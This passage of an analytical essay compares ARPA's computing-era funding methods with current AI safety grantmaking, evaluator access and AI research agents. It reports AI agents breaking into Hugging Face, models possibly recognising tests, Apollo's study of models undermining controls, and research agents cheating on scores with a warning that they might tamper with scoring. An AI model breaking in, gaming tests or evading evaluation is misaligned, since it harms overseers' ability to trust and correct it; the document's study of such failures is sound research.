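*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) argues that the ARPA model suits research with a practical mission, on early-stage technologies, in fields where existing funders and companies are neglecting good ideas. It bases this on cases and theory rather than a statistical test. Interactive computing in 1962 fits the description very well, so IPTO's lucky timing may have been a condition for its other methods to work, as much as a separate cause of its results.

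### New attempts

Alan Kay helped start the Human Advancement Research Community in 2016 in an attempt to revive the way ARPA and Xerox PARC had worked. It had experienced people and a broad aim, but it soon lost its funding. It did not last long enough to test whether Kay was right about the research, but it shows how much the method depends on a patron who keeps funding it.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened in 2023 with a more secure patron, the government. Its program directors have wide discretion, and one of its programs concerns AI safety. In Bonvillian, King and colleagues' *Visions of ARPA*, a collection of essays about designing the agency, the physicist Richard Jones asked whether it would be "an experiment in science policy". ARIA is an experiment only in a loose sense, because Britain did not set up a second agency with different rules for comparison.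 If its research takes as long as early computing did to produce its main results, they will not appear until the 2030s.

NSF is testing something closer to block funding through a program it previewed in late 2025 as Tech Labs and now calls X-Labs. According to MeriTalk, NSF plans to spend up to $1.5 billion on it over ten years. AIP's FYI traces the idea to people who wanted flexible block grants for teams outside universities. One of them, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, had proposed 25 such laboratories with $10 million to $50 million a year each. His plan would have cost at least $250 million a year, while NSF's program would average at most $150 million.

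NSF will give each X-Lab team at most $1.5 million in an initial phase and $50 million a year in the next. The program's average yearly budget would pay for only three laboratories at that maximum. Project MAC averaged $3.1 million a year, roughly $30 million at today's prices, so an X-Lab could be about as large as IPTO's biggest university project.

NSF promises X-Labs teams autonomy but pays them by milestones, which is closer to Heilmeier's approach than Licklider's. It also wants full-time teams in independent institutions, while IPTO paid for university laboratories in which graduate students did much of the work. X-Labs could therefore succeed at research and still do little to train a new generation of researchers.

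FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* points out that the program takes only about 2 percent of NSF's research budget, so the risk is modest. NSF could learn more from the program by tracking the strongest rejected teams as well as the funded ones.

### Ranking the causes

The list below ranks the causes by how strong the evidence is that each one helped, which is different from how much it helped.

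1. A rich patron in an open field. IPTO could buy its groups computers that a typical NSF grant could not. This explains why it could do more than other funders of its time, but not whether a different office with the same money would have done as well.

2. Long terms. The HHMI study supports these directly. They rank below money because HHMI's scientists also had larger budgets and because nobody has repeated the comparison for teams that build systems.

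3. Able managers with discretion. Such managers clearly choose differently from reviewers, but there is still no good estimate of how much better or worse their choices are in the long run.

4. Block funding. The best examples of its benefits come from a single university, Carnegie. IPTO nearly always combined it with long terms, and HHMI's awards go to individuals, so there is little evidence about block funding on its own.

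5. Community meetings. Fuchs' interviews and Kay's visit to Illinois both show ideas moving between people who met because of ARPA. But Allen Newell, who was just as successful, saw little point in the investigators' meetings.

6. A shared aim. DARPA's speech program is the best example in its favor, and the failure of automatic programming is the best one against. HHMI's scientists did well without any common goal, though they were not trying to build parts of one system.

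7. Few centers. Most of the benefits that people attribute to concentration came from awards large enough to buy a computer and pay a team. This justifies a minimum size for an award, but not a small number of winners. Berkeley's Project Genie did very well with modest equipment, while Multics, at the best-funded center, ran far behind schedule.

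## How is technical AI safety research funded now?

Technical AI safety has several funders, and the largest, Coefficient Giving, chooses what to fund much as IPTO did. It is a philanthropic organization, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The field also depends on AI companies, which own the most advanced models, employ many researchers and give some grants to outsiders.

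### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving relies on staff who know the research. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page from a program that mentors newcomers, describes two kinds of grantmaking there. In the passive kind, staff judge proposals they receive. In the active kind, they investigate a possible project, interview outside experts and pitch neglected work to people who might do it. One program officer, Jake Mendel, used to be a research scientist at Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers. IPTO also hired from the groups it funded.

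Coefficient Giving also makes open calls. Its *Request for Proposals* invited technical research in 2025. The more recent *Project Tailwind* is for people willing to start new organizations and take on problems that "no one owns".

Some of Coefficient Giving's grants are very large. One went to Resolution, a laboratory formerly called Sequent, which works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well the laboratory hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution can pass a small part of the money on to other researchers. If the base lasted four years, it would come to $27 million a year, about what MIT's Project MAC received annually in today's prices.

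Resolution's $160M grant is close to block funding, since it supports a whole laboratory. The process took only six weeks, according to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*. Resolution pays more than universities and nonprofits usually do, but less than the leading AI companies when equity is included.

The nonprofit Redwood Research also has a large grant, of $36 million. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

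In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety. If 45 people direct $300 million, each handles almost $7 million on average. Hazell expected the total to pass $1 billion soon, which would raise the average to about $22 million unless funders hire more staff.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide, warns that much of the new money might take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. Both sources were trying to recruit grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder, but the arithmetic supports their claims.

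### Calls from governments and foundations

Most other funders pay for a project that the applicant describes in advance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run at least three such programs. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes an international fund that began in 2025. AISI's *Grants* describes the smaller Challenge Fund and AISI's first program, which chose 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI's risks and is now closed to applications. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation created by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has a program called Science of Trustworthy AI. It also has a pilot program, described in *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, for methods that detect deception by examining a model's inner workings.

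| Program | Size of an award | How applicants get one |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Open call |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | Short application, then a full one developed with AISI's staff |
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Up to $5 million, over one to three years | Open call tied to a research agenda |
| Schmidt interpretability pilot | $300,000 to $1 million, over one to three years | Open call to individuals, teams and institutions |

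The Alignment Project awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000. In February, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that a second round would come later that year, and AISI told applicants in *Our priority research areas* to expect it in the summer. AISI now considers a similar program unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

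The Challenge Fund's published timetable allows about eight to ten weeks from first application to decision. AISI then pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A group therefore needs enough money to cover its costs until AISI pays.

ARIA, Britain's version of ARPA, has an AI safety program called Safeguarded AI. It set out to develop AI systems that could give mathematical guarantees about their behavior. ARIA planned to fund a dedicated team to do the machine learning research this required, but canceled the award shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the program's leader said such a team had become less valuable because AI companies would probably produce many of the same capabilities anyway. He thought he would probably have chosen no team. When he mentioned this, ARIA's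 chief technology officer suggested canceling the award immediately.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a May 2026 revision that narrowed the program to mathematical tools for checking systems and the use of those tools in cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, formerly the program's technical specialist, is now its director. She says in *Safeguarded AI* that one test for any ARIA program is whether the result is unlikely without ARIA's help, and the canceled award no longer met it. Also in May 2026, ARIA issued a cybersecurity call with two tracks and work organized in sprints. It reviews proposals that arrive at other times in quarterly batches, expects to fund only a few, and may fund none in a given quarter.

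In the United States, NSF opened a $20 million program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. Open Philanthropy provided part of the money, and NSF used peer review to choose university projects. DARPA supports related research for military purposes. Its AI Quantified program looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can do, and its SABER program tests how an enemy might attack AI systems on the battlefield.

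### What the companies pay for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay for their safety teams out of their own budgets, so grant totals do not include this work. The companies decide what their teams study, and can give them models and data that outsiders never see. Anthropic also runs a fellowship that pays people to do safety research for several months with its staff as mentors.

Companies also support outside research. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the British government, which is roughly a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the fund, so some of its money comes from companies whose products the research is about.

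Other awards provide computing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download.

Some organizations avoid money from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, does not take donations from these companies or their employees, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as AISI. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

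### How many researchers are there?

The best-known count of people working on technical AI safety in 2025 is about 600 full-time equivalents, with part-time jobs added together. According to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, they worked in 68 organizations, and their number was growing by 21 percent a year, which would bring it to about 725 in 2026. Another 500 or so worked on AI governance and policy. For comparison, Project MAC alone had 475 staff in its third year, though many of them had other duties at MIT.

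The count is probably too low because it covers only organizations that explicitly call their work AI safety. It can miss a professor who spends half the week on the subject, or a safety researcher on a company's general engineering team. 80,000 Hours has estimated that several thousand people, including researchers at universities and large companies, work on major risks from AI. That subject is wider than technical safety, so the number of technical safety researchers is probably between the two figures.

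The same omissions make it hard to say what share of safety researchers work in universities, nonprofits, companies or government. Government is easiest to measure because AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood are also fairly easy to measure. Companies and universities are hardest because their safety work often overlaps with other research.

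Some universities have centers for AI safety. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, with Open Philanthropy as its main early funder. King's College London and Imperial College London started a doctoral training center in safe and trusted AI in 2019, and the University of York opened one on the safety of autonomous systems in 2024. Both British programs define safety more broadly than most of the funders above. The British government pays such centers to train a fixed number of yearly intakes. No major university appears to have a department of AI safety. Most students who specialize in it take a degree in computer science or a related subject and look for a supervisor who shares their interest.

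### Who controls the models and computers?

ARPA could buy a laboratory its own computer, and the researchers could do almost anything they liked with it. A funder today can buy computing time, but the most capable AI models, called frontier models, belong to a few companies that keep the weights secret.

Anyone can pay to send questions to a model that a company has released. This is enough to test how the model behaves, but some research needs more access. For example, a researcher who suspects that training taught a model to hide its mistakes would want to find out when this began by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and looking at the training data used between them. Only the company has the checkpoints and the data. Outsiders can examine and retrain an open-weight model, but they may not know whether the results apply to a stronger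 model.

Computing is expensive too. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing for experiments beyond a typical academic budget. Schmidt's applicants can ask for computing money or use the foundation's machines, according to *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* (Griffin, 2026). These offers help researchers run experiments on models they can already get, but don't give them access to a company's unreleased models.

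### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may already have used a dangerous model internally for a long time. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in making this case because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the example supports the argument.

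Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR's staff would get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and office space. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work.

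The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms of publication. Anthropic cannot block METR's findings, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

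Those redactions can remove important evidence. An early example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of information is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of it.

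OpenAI started a more limited arrangement a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 16, names four assessors:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results.
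- Transluce, a research organization, has a six-week pilot to check whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception.
- Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI gives each group the access it considers necessary for the agreed task, which can include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

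The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. The criticism is fair, since a safety employee would not normally be confined to one agreed question for six weeks. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

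Both companies chose which organizations to admit. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with others. A university researcher with a good idea for studying an unreleased model must either persuade the company to grant access or join an organization that already has it.

### Money that may be coming

Funding may grow much larger as people who own shares in AI companies begin to sell them. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and it covers giving to every cause. If 1 percent went to AI safety, the field would receive about $400 million a year, perhaps as much as its grantmakers direct now.

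Anthropic has since gone public. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. They have not spent that money yet, and the pledges include no set amount for safety research.

The same wealth could shrink quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter relayed an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and another large donor, Jaan Tallinn, also had much of their wealth in AI. Another commenter suggested that a crash might matter less because safety funding would be worth less if AI progress had slowed. But a laboratory that had hired staff relying on those donations would still have to pay them.

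## Which features could AI safety funders reuse?

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, looked for lessons in the history of other fields. In its report *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious ways to build a research field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and centers, often work. He looked most closely at bioethics, which funders probably helped transform for $10 million to $20 million, though he couldn't be sure how it would have grown without them.

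IPTO used many of the same methods as the cases he described, though it was not one of them. Some of these methods may suit AI safety less well, because IPTO worked in a field with one rich patron and very expensive computers.

### A researcher with the authority to fund

Licklider could choose quickly because he knew many people in his field, could visit the main laboratories himself, and had a boss who left him alone. Coefficient Giving has been trying to decide faster too. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The organization approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

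However, the field is now too big for one person to follow. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 and is limited mainly by staff time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026, posted as lukeprog), Muehlhauser estimated that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. He especially wanted people who could spot a gap in the field and recruit someone to start an organization to fill it.

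Several readers disagreed. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that the field already had one grantmaker for every 28 people working in it, and suggested that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires people for a month or two to give away millions based on fairly simple judgments. Both objections are reasonable for grants to well-known groups, but finding a founder for an organization that doesn't exist yet takes much longer, as a Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied to Abramovitch.

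It is also unclear how well anyone can pick good safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score AI-written proposals. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another about which of two was better only 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent for preferences they felt strongly about. A commenter on the *TASTE* post calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so a grantmaker who spends days on one may do better.

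Still, this is a good reason not to let one person's taste determine what a whole field studies. AI safety would be better off with several independent funders, each led by a researcher who talks to colleagues and then decides alone. People IPTO rejected could at least apply to NSF or the Navy.

*What's wrong with grantmaking* proposes that some people work out which projects the field needs and others judge who could run them. The Institute for Progress already pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, then helps to find a leader. Dividing the work this way would save grantmakers time, but imposing a plan on the person who has to carry it out can go badly, as it did in Douglas Engelbart's unproductive first year on a project that Licklider had redesigned.

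### Block funding and the number of centers

Block funding worked at MIT and Carnegie because the laboratories' leaders could tell good work from bad and their researchers needed the same expensive equipment. Safety groups have a similar need, since experiments on large models take engineers and a lot of computing. Jason Crawford, on the blog The Roots of Progress, argues that funders should give block funding to organizations with hundreds of scientists. He notes that a principal investigator now has to be a researcher, manager, administrator and fundraiser.

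Coefficient Giving is moving toward large, multi-year grants. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. AIP reported that Caleb Watney wanted the government to fund his proposed X-Labs for seven years. Coefficient Giving has since hired Watney, though to work on AI policy.

DARPA itself now does almost the opposite in *AI Forge*, a joint program with NSF that pays universities for research on understanding, controlling and securing AI systems. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, 129 institutions participate, each can submit one proposal per round, and a council picks the winners. Awards last 12 months, and the first round capped them at $1.5 million. This process may well find researchers whom a circle like Licklider's would have missed, but a laboratory with only one year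 of funding would hesitate to take on a doctoral student.

Long block grants can also keep a mistaken line of research going. A funder could review each group after two years and, if the review went badly, pay for one more year while the staff found other work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute does much the same with its biologists.

The case for having only a few centers is weaker than it was in 1963, because groups can now rent computing. Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that existing organizations could not grow fast enough to employ all the talented people available. He had recently started an AI safety organization, Apollo Research, and warned readers that he was biased. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* defends the Long-Term Future Fund by arguing that bigger funders overlook people who need only a little money. Even supporters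 of large independent research organizations, writing for FAS, still see a role for universities and individual fellowships.

### An illustration: $25 million a year

Suppose a funder has $25 million a year for five years. It could give five centers $5 million a year each, or make 100 one-year grants of $250,000 every year. Centers of this size are realistic, since NSF is spending $90 million over five years on three new science centers, or $6 million a year each.

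The other numbers in this example are invented. Each researcher costs $250,000 a year, including computing. One in five new applications succeeds, and three in five grantees who ask for another year get it. An application takes 100 working days for a center and 10 for a small grant.

| | Five centers | 100 one-year grants |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers employed at any time | 100 | 100 |
| Original researchers with money for all five years | 100 | 13 |
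| Applications over five years | 25 | 1,700 |
| Working days spent on applications | 2,500 | 17,000 |
| Different grantees over five years | 5 | 260 |
| Loss from one bad choice | $25 million | $250,000 |

Only about 13 of the original 100 small grantees last five years, because each has to win four renewals in a row with a 60% chance each time. The 1,700 applications consist of 500 in the first year and 300 in each later year, when 100 grantees apply to continue and 200 newcomers compete for the 40 free places. At 220 working days a year, writing them takes about 77 years of work, much of it by people who get nothing. The real burden could be higher, because grantees have to make the same pitch separately to every funder, according to *We're building grantmaking.ai*.

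If one choice in five is wrong and the funder never notices, it wastes $25 million on average under either plan. But there is a 26 percent chance that at least two of the five centers are bad, which would waste $50 million or more. A loss that large is extremely unlikely with the small grants if the mistakes are independent. Closing a bad center after three years reduces the loss from that center from $25 million to $15 million.

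The mistakes might not be independent, though. The researcher Eric Drexler thinks AI safety researchers have too readily assumed that capable AI systems will resemble animals, which puts the field's problems "in a dangerously narrow frame". If the people choosing the grantees share a mistaken assumption, all 260 grantees may share it too, so small grants increase the variety of ideas only if different people choose the grantees.

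A mixture looks better than either plan. The funder could spend $15 million a year on three centers and $10 million on 40 small grants, then promote the best small groups when a center closes. ARIA had another useful idea for the safety team it later decided not to fund. It planned to pay several groups for about four months to write full proposals.

### Shared equipment

ARPA could give a laboratory its equipment, but safety funders can't buy the leading AI companies' unreleased models. A shared facility could offer computing, engineers and open-weight models, and could negotiate with the companies for access for many small groups. MOSIS, which let hundreds of institutions make chips without owning a factory, is a better precedent for such a facility than Project MAC's mainframe.

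AI Forge already does part of this by providing cloud computing and model credits separately from a project's main budget. The need is greatest at universities. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that the field underuses academics and that the research requires substantial computing, time and sustained support.

Results from open models sometimes apply to stronger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested ways to reduce problems such as deception in small open models. The methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging, but a small model may be incapable of the behavior that most worries researchers in a large one.

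### Meetings

ARPA's contractors had strong reasons to attend its meetings, because one office paid them all and they could seldom use one another's programs. They also broadly agreed on what they were trying to build. Safety researchers, by contrast, can exchange papers and code in minutes, and they agree less about their subject. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) found no consensus on what the field covers. Many researchers concentrate on possible catastrophes from future systems, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include bias and privacy.

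Meetings on narrower questions would therefore probably work better. Several funders could bring together everyone working on, say, how to detect deception, and have rival groups try to break each other's methods. Students could also meet separately, without their supervisors, as ARPA's students did.

Such meetings could easily become exclusive, so the organizers should keep places for critics and people without grants. They also have a practical reason to include neighboring fields. In his history, Muehlhauser thought that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology had grown slowly partly because their advocates disparaged scientists in neighboring fields.

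### Students and successors

ARPA's contracts often lasted long enough for a student to finish a doctorate. Some support for safety students is much less secure. For example, the company Mace AI is funding a fellowship for one doctoral student in a University of Virginia AI safety laboratory for one academic year, with an option to renew (Mace AI, 2026).

A funder could instead promise students five years of support that they keep even if their supervisor leaves or their interests change. If each student costs $100,000 a year, 50 students would cost as much as one center in the illustration. Students do research long before they graduate, as ARPA-funded students did on the ARPANET, so this support could be useful even if powerful AI arrives within a few years.

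IPTO's early directors could choose their own successors only while they could find able researchers willing to move to Washington. AI safety funders have more candidates, but companies compete for them. A funder could hire its next director a year before the current one leaves, so that the two can work together, and it should search outside its own circle. When Muehlhauser cited four colleagues to show that Coefficient Giving hires people early in their careers, Jenna Parr replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

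A director hired from outside may not care about the same research as their predecessor. ARPA's contractors feared this when Colonel Russell took over. A year's overlap would give the outgoing director time to find out, and money already committed to laboratories would protect them if the new director had other priorities.

### Where AI safety differs from early computing

Anyone could see whether a time-sharing system worked, but an AI model that behaves well in a test may be safe or may have recognized that it was being tested. A funder who visits a safety laboratory therefore learns less than Lawrence Roberts did on his visits. It would make sense for funders to pay a second group to try to refute every important result, which ARPA seldom needed to do.

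Graduates who left for industry were one of ARPA's successes because they took interactive computing with them. A safety researcher may also do more good at an AI company, with access to its best models, but somebody has to be free to criticize the company. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that outside researchers may be more comfortable disagreeing with a laboratory or pointing out irresponsible behavior. The fund supports such work, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point is sound. Funders should track how many of their students stay independent and pay enough to keep some of them.

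Company money can also influence which questions researchers study. ARM Fund thinks AI companies favor safety topics that suit their strengths, such as work on large current models, and neglect others. Public money doesn't remove this influence entirely. DARPA defined AI Forge's research challenges in a workshop with eight leading AI companies. These companies know their systems best, but they are unlikely to suggest research that might keep a product off the market. A safer arrangement would let companies pay into a common fund while independent researchers chose the topics and kept the right to publish.

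ARPA wanted faster computers and better programs, but AI safety funders have to worry that their research will speed up the technology they are trying to make safe. When NSF announced AI Forge, NSF official Erwin Gianchandani predicted that it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". Methods that make a model more reliable also make it more valuable as a product. Refusing to fund anything with this side effect would rule out much of the field, so funders have to judge whether a project helps safety more than it speeds up AI development, although nobody has a good way to measure this.

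AI safety researchers may also have less time than ARPA's, who could wait a decade or more for large results. Coefficient Giving thinks AI that transforms society could arrive within the next few years, while a five-year award made now would run until the end of 2031. This makes a detailed five-year plan nearly useless, but it isn't a reason to avoid guaranteeing salaries for five years. The best precedent is Edward Feigenbaum's freedom to change subjects at Stanford.

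### What AI research agents change

AI agents found the methods that Chen and colleagues tested. Teams of five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared the results with one another. They worked on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). In a single trial, the agents did worse when they couldn't read one another's results.

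Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems and gave them up to eight hours each. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour per agent, a team would have cost roughly $130 for that time, not counting processors or the first literature survey, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

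The comparison is unfair to the researchers because they could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results. For problems with good tests, funders may now get more from paying for computing and better tests than from hiring another person to look for solutions. A small group with enough computing might also do work that once needed a large center.

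The agents' ideas varied little. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. The monitors caught these cases, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to cheat might tamper with the scoring. They also doubt that their results extend to research that is hard for people to check, which includes much of what safety funders care about most.

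Choosing what to study was harder for AI models. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal that researchers preferred in 60 percent of the 92 pairs in *TASTE*. Other researchers would do so in an estimated 77 percent. The margin of error was about 10 points, so the model may have been barely better than chance.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in more than 90,000 research proposals written by six models. The models could find the topics that researchers went on to study, but rarely the specific approaches. Experts thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind real papers in how likely they were to succeed.

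Training a model on past grant decisions may help a safety funder judge proposals. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, trained models on journals' past decisions, and these models judged ideas for management research better than leading general models did. But a model trained on a funder's decisions would learn the funder's existing preferences, and a committee that shared the tastes of Licklider's contemporaries might never have backed interactive computing.

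For now, agents would be more useful to a grantmaker as assistants. An agent could search for earlier attempts at an idea and perhaps run a small experiment before the grantmaker decided.
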